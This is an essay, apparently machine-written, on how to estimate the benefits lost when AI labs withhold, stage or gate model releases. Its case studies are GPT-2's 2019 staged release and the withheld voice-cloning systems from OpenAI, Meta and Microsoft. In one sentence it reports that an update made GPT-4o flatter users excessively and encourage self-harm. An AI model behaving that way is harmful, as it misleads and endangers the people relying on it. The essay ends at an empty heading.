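# Counting the Benefits Lost When an AI Lab Withholds or Stages a Model Release

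## What a lab withholds and what can be lost

After training a model, an AI developer decides who may use it, how soon, and with which of its abilities. Some models reach the public almost at once, while others stay inside the company for months, go only to approved customers, or are never released. Developers usually explain these restrictions by the harm they might prevent, such as fraud, hacking or help with building a weapon. But the restrictions also keep the model from people who would have put it to good use. How much those people lose depends on what the developer withholds, for how long, and what they can use instead.

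### Five kinds of restriction

People often say that a lab "held back" a model when they mean one of five different acts. The simplest is full withholding, in which the model works but nobody outside the company can use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) calls such a system fully closed. In the most extreme cases, only a small group inside the company knows that the model exists. Outsiders cannot estimate the loss from a model they have never heard of, so any public tally of losses will tend to miss these cases.

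In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps and watches for harm before taking the next one. The steps can be model sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The steps can also be groups of people, which is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term. When the steps are sizes, users waiting for the large version lose only the benefits it would add, because the small version already does part of the same work.

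Under gated access, only people or organizations the developer has approved can use the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists vetted researchers, auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as typical recipients. The loss falls on everyone without access, and it is small if the developer has approved those with the most to gain.

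A developer can instead give the model to everyone with some capabilities blocked. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to do this, such as filters that stop outputs resembling malware or the genetic sequence of a virus, and limits on how much text the model can take in at once or on its use of other software. Most users notice little, but the restrictions hinder people whose legitimate work resembles the misuse the developer fears, such as a security analyst who needs to take malware apart.

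Withdrawal removes a model that people already use. It can do more harm than an equally long delay before release, because users have built the model into their work and dropped older methods. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built, and that in some industries this could cause deaths or serious economic harm. They recommend that developers prepare fallback systems. They also suggest keeping a list of approved users who keep access when everyone else loses it, which turns a withdrawal into gated access.

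Developers can combine these measures. Auditors may get the full model while the public gets a filtered one, so the loss differs from user to user.

### Hosted models and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). If the weights are open, anyone can download them.

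A developer can reverse a release only if it hosts the model itself. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the general case for hosted access, which lets a developer limit how people use a model and keep them from modifying it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse, but this does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Gating downloads does not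 solve the problem either, because, as Solaiman points out, approved recipients can pass the weights on, whereas a developer can cut off an approved user of a hosted model.

This irreversibility makes mistakes with open weights more serious, which gives developers a reason to start with hosted access and publish the weights later, if at all. But people also use open weights to keep sensitive data private on their own machines, adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and study models' inner workings. These users still lose out when a developer offers only hosted access.

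Whether a lab hosts a model or releases its weights also affects what anyone can measure afterwards. The developer of a hosted model has records of its good and bad uses. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models spread with no such central record, which makes it harder to weigh their harms against their benefits.

### Forgone benefit

The forgone benefit of a restriction is the value people would have gained from the model, beyond what they got from the best substitute they had, over the time the developer withheld it. As a sum over users and months:

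F = Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, Vᵢₜ − Sᵢₜ)

Here i is a user and t is a month in which that user lacks the model. V is what the model would have been worth to the user that month and S is what the best substitute was worth, both net of the price the user pays. A user's loss is never below zero, because someone who already has a better tool would not switch.

In a hypothetical case, a developer withholds a model for six months. Two million people would each have gained $10 a month from it, beyond what their current tools give them, so the loss is $20 million a month, or $120 million in total. If a rival releases a product after two months that supplies 80% of the same gain, users lose $40 million in the first two months and then $2 each per month, which adds $16 million over the remaining four. The total is then $56 million, less than half the first figure, although the developer has behaved the same way.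 If the rival's product arrives after four months instead, the total is $88 million.

An estimate of forgone benefit depends heavily on how it treats substitutes. The gap between leading closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how soon a substitute may come, though a rival's closed model may arrive sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months".

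Those are averages over many tests, but people need a substitute for a particular job. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore defines an adequate substitute separately for each kind of user and each capability, because another model may be good enough at finding software flaws and still be no help in deploying the repairs. In the invented case, suppose the rival's product does not work in the language of 200,000 of the two million users. Those users keep losing the full $10 a month, which raises the total loss from $56 million to $62.4 million. Test averages can also overstate the loss, because a model that scores higher may add little to what people get done. Hua (2026) found this in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which studied programmers who lost access to one model and fell back on the next best.

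### Putting a value on use

The invented $10 represents consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a service that costs $20 has a surplus of $10. Sales figures miss most of this value for products that are free or nearly free, so researchers ask people how much money they would want to give the product up, an amount economists call willingness to accept.

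In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used this method on a sample of American users in March 2026. Each respondent said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. The researchers calculated an average value of $124.50 a month from the share who refused at each price. For 115 million users, that is about $172 billion a year. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that a later survey wave raised the figure to $183 billion by July 2026.

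The survey question is about losing every AI tool at once, but a person who cannot get one new model still has the others, so neither number measures the loss from withholding a single model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use several AI products do not value access significantly more than people who use one, and they suggest that the tools may largely replace each other for the average user. If so, the typical user loses little when one model is unavailable.

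The value is also distributed very unevenly among users. The median user would have given up AI for a month for about $11, less than a tenth of the mean, so a small group accounts for most of the total. The value of a new model may well be distributed the same way, in which case the forgone benefit depends mostly on whether that small group has access.

Consumer surplus also excludes the developer's profits and effects on third parties, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is not a full welfare analysis. The effects on third parties could matter a great deal. When a programmer uses a model to find and repair a flaw in widely used software, most of the benefit goes to people who never used the model and wouldn't think to mention it in a survey.

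### Losses that are late and losses that are permanent

Delaying a release postpones some benefits and prevents others entirely. A company that automates its invoicing in July instead of January loses six months of savings but is then roughly where it would have been. But a patient who dies in March gains nothing from a diagnostic model released in July, and a researcher who drops a project because they lack a tool may never return to it.

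Permanent losses must be calculated differently. The entry for March has to include all the later years the patient would have lived, which a monthly usage value does not capture. Even rare cases can therefore add substantially to the total. Suppose that 1,000 of the two million users in the invented example each abandon a project worth $20,000 before the rival's product appears. They are only one user in 2,000, but they add $20 million to a loss of $56 million. The rival's product prevents further losses of this kind but does not restore the projects already abandoned.

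Critics of drug regulation have made this point for decades in arguments about drug lag, the delay or loss of useful medicines that they attribute to approval requirements. *Deadly Overcaution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes much regulation, asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that for a terminal illness, trying a drug that fails harms the patient far less than missing one that works. The argument is strong for dying patients. But the question about yesterday's deaths assumes that the drug works, which the regulator did not yet know while people were waiting. And much everyday use of AI, such as drafting a letter or looking something up, can wait or be done with another tool. Anyone estimating the benefits lost for AI has to find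 out what share of its use has a deadline before treating those losses as morally comparable to the medical cases.

### Wrongful release and wrongful delay

A developer that cannot be sure whether a release will do more good than harm can make two errors. It can release a model that does net harm (wrongful release), or hold back one that would have done net good (wrongful delay). Both terms describe outcomes, not blame, because a careful developer with good tests can still make either error.

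Drug regulators describe the same two errors in statistical terms. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* defines a Type I error as approving a drug that lacks true efficacy or safety, and a Type II error as failing to approve one that is effective or safe. A regulator that asks for more proof can make fewer Type I errors, but will make more Type II errors. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, treat approval as this trade-off, quantify the harm from each error, and look for the rule with the lowest expected total harm.

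*The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* describes the first error as approving a drug that is inferior to its comparator, the treatment against which researchers judge it. Estimates of both the harm and the benefit of releasing an AI model need a similar comparison. For harm, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For benefit, the comparison is with the substitutes people already have. An estimate that accounts for the tools attackers already have but ignores those ordinary users already have will favor release, and the opposite omission will favor delay. The safety report also warns that several releases can each add a small, acceptable amount of risk but together add a large one.

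The two errors also differ in how visible their victims are. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page from a website critical of the US drug regulator, describes the victims of a wrongful approval as "identifiable and traceable", while hardly anyone acknowledges the victims of a wrongful refusal. When a product injures someone, investigators have a person, a date and an injury that they can try to connect to it. When a developer withholds a product, there is no use of it to investigate. Researchers may be able to estimate that, say, 30 of 1,000 patients who died would have lived with the product, but no record shows which 30. Families do not sue, and journalists have nobody to interview, so a decision maker who responds to visible harm will lean towards delay.

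According to the same page, wrongful approval is self-correcting because the harm comes to light and the regulator can act, but wrongful refusal is not. For AI that is only partly true. A developer can take a harmful hosted model offline, but open weights stay in circulation even after the damage is known, and the people they harm may not be able to trace the harm to a particular model. A wrongful delay sometimes comes to light too, when a rival releases something similar and the feared harm doesn't appear. The people who lose out when a model is withheld are usually hard to identify, except when a lab withdraws a model they already use. The developer then knows exactly which accounts it has cut off, and researchers can sometimes compare what those people produced before and after they lost access.

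## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version for almost nine months. The case is unusually well documented, since OpenAI published its reasons, monitoring results and a final report. Outsiders also built copies before the full version was released, so it is possible to check how long people really had to wait and what they could use in the meantime.

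### What OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). OpenAI published a technical paper and a model less than a tenth of that size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abusive or fake content on social media, and automate spam and phishing. It also expected good uses, such as writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition, but did not quantify the harms or the benefits.

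OpenAI described the decision as an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. It did not mention stages. Those came in May, when the company changed its position from withholding to staged release, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The public eventually got four sizes (OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the first three):

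| Parameters | Release | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| 774 million | August 2019 | First version of the report and a template for sharing agreements |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | A stronger detector and the updated report |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last step to November 5, which is 264 days after the announcement.

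OpenAI never set a numerical condition for releasing the next larger model. In May it listed factors it had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others might publish something similar, signs of misuse, and the strength of demand for beneficial uses. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed the plan. In February, by contrast, the plan had been to keep the model private until OpenAI saw a reason to release it. OpenAI also had no rule for how long each stage would last, and Solaiman found in 2023 that staged releases still had no standard time frame.

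Four research groups got early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. According to Solaiman and colleagues, who wrote OpenAI's report, the contract barred commercial use, required an update every four weeks, and let OpenAI block a publication on safety grounds. This access helped people study the model's harms, but nobody could use it to build a better grammar checker, and it did little for most of the people waiting for the models. OpenAI also chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board make that choice, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they shared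 unflattering results.

### Beneficial uses without numbers

In the November report's section on beneficial uses, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had seen people use GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar, help writers, produce poetry and other literary art, run games and chatbots, and answer medical questions. Some of these were working tools. Deep TabNine completed code in many programming languages, and Hugging Face, a language software company, built a web page where writers could generate text as they wrote.

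None of the entries includes a number of users, a value in money or time, or the loss from delay. The only figure in the section is the roughly two million code files in Deep TabNine's training data. The authors treated the list as evidence that larger models would bring further benefits, but they did not ask what people already using the small models lost during each month without the larger ones. They did acknowledge that they found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and they called for a principled framework for doing so.

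A staged release makes some of the missing numbers fairly easy to collect. When each larger size came out, OpenAI could have counted how many developers switched to it and asked them what it let them do that the smaller one had not. If few switched, or if those who did noticed little difference, the remaining delay probably withheld little benefit.

The list at least shows the kind of loss the delay caused. Almost everything on it can wait a few months, and the report stresses that the medical question-answering system was a proof of concept, not a product. It is hard to find anyone in the report who would have died or lost a business without the full model. Some researchers may have abandoned projects for good, but most of the loss was probably from benefits arriving late.

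### Misuse and detection

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 and a few announcing plans, but no working code and no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to media coverage of the announcement. They thought the people involved lacked the skills for a serious attempt, but were less confident about governments and well-funded criminal groups, whose activity is hard to observe. They knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

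The partners' experiments showed that misuse was possible. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on texts from four extremist ideologies, and the resulting models generated propaganda that mostly stayed true to its source. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain asked 200 people per model size to rate the credibility of a news story GPT-2 had generated. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI said in its final release post that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

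That is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, but it applies to benefits too. If the full model's news stories were hardly more convincing than those of the 774-million version, it may not have helped honest writers much more either. In that case, the last step of the delay, from August to November, prevented little harm and withheld little benefit. The test used only continuations of a single news article, so the gap between the two models may have been larger for code or poetry.

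Detection worked less well than OpenAI had hoped. A simple classifier could tell GPT-2's unrestricted output from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9%, with very few false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 posts come from a model, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts are human. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

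So the nine months did not produce a reliable defense. OpenAI released the full model because it had seen little misuse, had seen people put the smaller models to good use, and expected the full model to add little risk.

### What the critics said

Many researchers disliked the decision. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that critics, many of them academics, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI probably added to the discontent by letting selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model when most researchers could not get the model itself.

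Others objected on scientific grounds, because researchers could not replicate the results without the code and detailed training information, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* points out. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, urged the company to publish. The same magazine ran a defense of withholding the model, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research can only progress sustainably if developers consider misuse before release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a blog post published the day after the announcement, made a case for release without claiming to know the right answer.

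Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, raised the most important objection for counting lost benefits. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large models were the best tools for detecting their own output. If Cohen was right, the people working on countermeasures were among those who lost out.

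The evidence on this is mixed. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, Grover, and found that its largest version recognized text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, which supports Cohen. But OpenAI's best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it worked better than a detector built on a GPT-2 model of equal size. OpenAI had also published about 250,000 sample texts per model and setting in May, so outsiders could study the full model's output without having the model. They could not fine-tune it, however, and text from fine-tuned models was harder to detect.

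OpenAI said in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and that it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people time to talk. Jack Clark, its policy director, defended the release as a precedent. He argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work), and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intention but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. OpenAI itself blamed media attention for the discussion of misuse.

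### How long the delay really lasted

Anyone with enough computing power could try to train their own GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, though none had yet published a full-size copy.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to try replicating GPT-2, and announced a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* reports that the work took Leahy about 200 hours and €600 to €800 in cloud costs, with a Google research program providing the expensive computing for free. Leahy planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking with staff at OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes Leahy's explanation, shows that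 Leahy wanted researchers to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built something truly dangerous, and that the decision had little to do with GPT-2 itself. The copy also turned out to be weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had released, although Leahy's *Addendum* suggests it might still have helped someone build a better one.

The first full-size copy that anyone could download seems to have come from Brown University in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modeling trained it using about $50,000 of cloud computing provided by Google. On most of the datasets they tried, it predicted text about as well as OpenAI's original.

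MIT Technology Review mentioned the Brown copy on August 29, so the public had it at most 196 days after the announcement. For someone who needed a full-size model and could make do with this one, the delay lasted about six and a half months instead of nearly nine. Someone who only needed a decent text generator may have found what they wanted in May. The last ten weeks of the delay are the hardest to justify as protection. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the community a complete test case of a staged release.

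These dates don't show when substitutes would have appeared if OpenAI had published the full model at the start. Leahy held back a model to support a norm that OpenAI was promoting. Hugging Face and the Grover team also kept their larger models private for a time, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a version no bigger than those already public. When one lab's caution makes others cautious, users also lose the benefits of the other labs' models, but the delay prevents more harm if the danger is real.

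Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model of GPT-2's quality now costs about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019. Withholding GPT-2 could give defenders more time, but it could not permanently keep such models from people who would misuse them.

### What the absence of misuse can show

OpenAI may have seen so little misuse because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or because the staged release kept the best version from casual abusers while others prepared. People may also have misused the model where OpenAI could not see it.

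The monitoring does not separate these explanations well. For most of the period the public had only the smaller models, so the lack of observed misuse that spring and summer is little evidence of what people would have done with the full one. Finding nothing is also weak evidence if the search misses most misuse. Suppose someone thought GPT-2 equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and expected the monitoring to miss harmful use four times out of five. After OpenAI found nothing, they should still put the chance that the model was harmful at 44% (0.8 divided by 1.8).

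The ten weeks after the Brown copy appeared are more informative, because anyone could download a full-size model and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse. If the delay had been preventing much low-skilled abuse, some of it should have shown up then. Ten weeks is short, and the skilled groups that worried OpenAI would have been the hardest to spot, but this evidence counts against the need for the final stage.

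Later experience suggests that OpenAI was right to expect misuse of text generators but partly wrong about its form. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through its own servers, where it could monitor use. It could not do this with GPT-2, which people ran on their own machines. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also heard of large productivity gains in tasks like copywriting, but acknowledged that it did not understand the net effects well.

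### Later judgments

Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back at the decision in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark compares the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it. In another quoted passage, he says that using imagined future risks to justify present policy is a big problem.

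OpenAI became more critical of its GPT-2 decision in March 2025, when its *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and traced that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, for which the company needed to practice. OpenAI now favors iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, learns from how people use them, and improves the next one. It repeated this preference in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after pausing internal access to a model whose failures its tests had missed.

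Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 account. In the posts that Nolan quotes, he says that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, that many security experts had thanked it for its caution, and that none of this assumed a sudden jump. He worried more about the burden of proof, because a company that dismisses concerns as alarmist until it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger will keep releasing models by default.

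The documents from 2019 partly support both sides. In the February announcement, OpenAI cited spam, impersonation and fake news, and its reasoning did not depend on a sudden jump to AGI. But Clark defended the release that August as preparation for AGI, and OpenAI did not adopt the steps Brundage describes until May. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi warns against concluding that OpenAI did something stupid without understanding exactly why it was a mistake, which seems right. Even if this was a wrongful delay, it could have been a sensible choice in February 2019, when OpenAI did not know how quickly others would catch up or how people would use the model. People again drew the comparison with GPT-2 in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

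### A rough bound on the cost

Since OpenAI published no figures for users or value, any estimate of the loss rests on assumptions. For a high case, suppose one million people would have used the full model every month, and each would have gained $11 a month beyond what the smaller versions gave them. Both numbers are high because few people in 2019 could easily run such a model, and in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median American user in 2026 wanted roughly $11 to give up every AI tool for a month. The loss is then $11 million a month, or about $71 million by the time the Brown copy was available. If the copy was no use to anyone, the loss continues until November 5 and reaches about $95 million.

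In a low case, 50,000 users would each have gained $1 a month, or about $320,000 in total by late August. Some people also spent resources rebuilding a model that already existed. Five copies, at the Brown team's cost of $50,000 each, would add $250,000, although some of those people might have trained similar models anyway.

The estimated loss therefore ranges from about half a million dollars to just under $100 million, mostly because nobody knows how many people would have used the model. At the $71 million figure, the delay was worthwhile if it had at least a 1% chance of preventing about $7 billion in harm. In the low case, a 1% chance of preventing about $57 million would have been enough. Even the high case equals only about five hours of the value that Americans got from AI in 2026, according to the same survey. A similar delay could lose much more value now if users had no good substitute.

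The estimate also stops in November 2019. OpenAI did not release another open language model until 2025. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said customers needed an open model for specialized tasks and for control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). About two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though not everyone there agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users with those needs may well have lost more in the years after GPT-2 than during the nine months of staging. But OpenAI was selling hosted access by then, so safety is unlikely to be the only reason they had to wait.

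## Voice cloning systems kept from the public

A voice cloning system takes a short recording of a person and some text, and produces speech that sounds like that person reading the text. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each announced a system that works from a few seconds of audio, and each kept it from the public, citing the risk of misuse. People waited about six months for a full-size substitute for GPT-2, but voice cloning was already on sale when OpenAI announced its system, so most people who wanted it could get it elsewhere. However, some possible users were losing their ability to speak, and even a short delay could matter a great deal to them.

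### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine needs a 15-second sample to clone a voice. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 29, 2024) described the system, and its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) explained the method. The model trains on recordings paired with transcripts and learns to predict the sounds a speaker is most likely to make for a given text. To produce speech, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles the way the person in the sample would have read the words. OpenAI does not have to retrain the model for each new speaker.

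OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023, and in November it gave developers six preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. The public therefore had part of the system months before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI withheld the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice, which it began testing privately with partners in late 2023. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about 10 developers had access by March. OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100, but cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists.

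The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to get explicit permission from each speaker, to tell listeners that the voice came from AI, and not to let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also put a hidden marker in the audio to trace its source. It said that any wide release, by any company, should include a check that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go" list that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and called for public education, legal protection for voices and better ways to trace where audio comes from. Most of these steps were for others to take, and, as with GPT-2, OpenAI set no date and no measure of progress.

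A year later the tool was still unreleased, as BGR noted. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, an OpenAI product for companies that want a distinctive brand voice. More than two and a half years after the Voice Engine announcement, OpenAI's current documentation still restricts voices made from recordings to "eligible customers", who have to apply through the sales team. Each speaker must record a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice in the sample must match it. This check is one of the two safeguards from 2024, but the documentation doesn't mention the other, a no-go list. The documentation doesn't mention Voice Engine either, so Custom Voices may run on a newer model, though it does the same job.

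### The benefits OpenAI described

OpenAI's March 2024 post was more specific about benefits than its GPT-2 announcement had been. It described five uses and named a partner for each.

| Partner | Use | Result OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Learning, an education company | Reading help for children and people who cannot read | More content for a wider audience |
| HeyGen, a video company | Translating videos in the speaker's own voice | Translations that keep the speaker's accent |
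| Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers | Spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng | None |
| Livox, a communication app for people with disabilities | Distinctive voices for people who cannot speak | Users can choose a voice and keep it across languages |
| Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of a hospital group in Rhode Island | Giving patients back a voice they have lost | One young patient's voice, copied from a school video |

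OpenAI did not measure an outcome for any of these uses. It did not say how many children used the reading material or whether they read better, or whether health workers learned more from spoken feedback than from text. The hospital's case is the most concrete, but it involves only one patient, who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor and got back a recognizable voice.

Of these uses, only HeyGen's and the hospital's required copying a particular person's voice. A reading program can use an actor's voice, and a health worker needs the right language more than a familiar speaker. OpenAI argued that preset voices represent too few kinds of speaker, which matters for Livox's users, who may not want to sound like everyone else with the same app. OpenAI now lets any developer create a new voice from a written description. But these voices work only in its live conversation product, not in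 the text-to-speech service that a device reading typed words aloud would normally use.

Livox also benefited less from access than OpenAI's description suggests. Its chief executive, Carlos Pereira, told TechCrunch in 2025 that the tool's need for an internet connection was an obstacle, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*. An estimate of the lost benefits based on the number of people who cannot speak would count many who could not have used Voice Engine even if OpenAI had released it.

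### Voicebox and VALL-E 2

Meta had withheld a similar system, Voicebox, nine months before OpenAI's announcement. Voicebox can copy a voice from a two-second sample, produce speech in six languages, and repair recordings, for example by replacing a sentence interrupted by a barking dog. In its research announcement, Meta said it would not release the model or the code "because of the potential risks of misuse", without naming any particular misuse. It published audio samples and a research paper, which explains how to build a classifier that distinguishes Voicebox's output from real speech, though such a tool has little use while nobody outside Meta can run Voicebox.

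Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* names two specific risks of VALL-E 2: fooling voice identification systems and impersonating a particular speaker. It also says that any real-world use should include ways to confirm the speaker's approval and detect synthetic speech. These resemble OpenAI's conditions, but Microsoft does not offer to release the model once someone meets them. It calls VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and has no plans to put it in a product or give the public access.

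Meta and Microsoft both listed benefits for people with disabilities. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) suggests that visually impaired people could hear friends' messages in those friends' voices, and in its research announcement Meta also mentioned giving speech to people who cannot speak. Microsoft mentioned people with aphasia (loss of language, often after a stroke) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. Neither company estimated how many people would benefit or compared its model with products those people could already buy. OpenAI let a few organizations try its model.

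Meta's technical results give some idea of how much better Voicebox was than an available tool. Meta compared it with YourTTS, an earlier system with published code, at making a speaker of one language talk in another. Voicebox garbled 5.2% of words, compared with 10.9% for YourTTS, and scored 0.481 for similarity to the speaker, compared with 0.335. That is a large improvement for someone translating films, and probably also for a fraudster, since both want clear speech that sounds like the right person.

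According to Ecosyste.ms' *Meta-voicebox*, the company Speechify opened a public project to rebuild Voicebox on June 16, 2023, the month Meta announced it. The last change to the code came three days later, so the project may never have produced a working model.

### What people could buy instead

On the day OpenAI announced Voice Engine, Fortune (2024) reported that several startups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public. By then, New Hampshire authorities were investigating automated calls that had imitated President Biden's voice just before the state's presidential primary. Only about 10 developers had Voice Engine, so the caller almost certainly used another tool.

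Voice Engine would have been cheaper. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* cites an estimated price of about $1 per hour of speech. ElevenLabs, one of the startups, charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters, which is a little under two hours at a normal speaking pace, or about $6 an hour. Someone who found the two equally good therefore lost about $5 per hour of speech, or about $50 a month for a podcaster who needed 10 hours.

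The available clones were also good. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in September 2025, compared ElevenLabs voices with recordings of real people. Listeners found the clones convincing, but not more human-sounding than the recordings. The test came 18 months after OpenAI's announcement, so the products on sale in March 2024 may have been worse.

Fraudsters could buy the same products, and few of the sellers checked who was buying. The American consumer organization Consumer Reports tested six services, and its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) concludes that four of them lacked basic protection against cloning someone without permission. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) explains that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick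 a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got past this by playing an old recording through a computer speaker. Descript made the speaker read out a consent statement, which is harder to fake unless the user first clones the voice with another service and has the clone read the statement.

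OpenAI's consent sentence has the same weakness. But anyone who can fake it already has a working clone and has little need for another. A determined fraudster will use whichever service has the weakest checks, so OpenAI's caution could do little to protect people while its competitors only required users to tick a box.

### What the fraud figures can show

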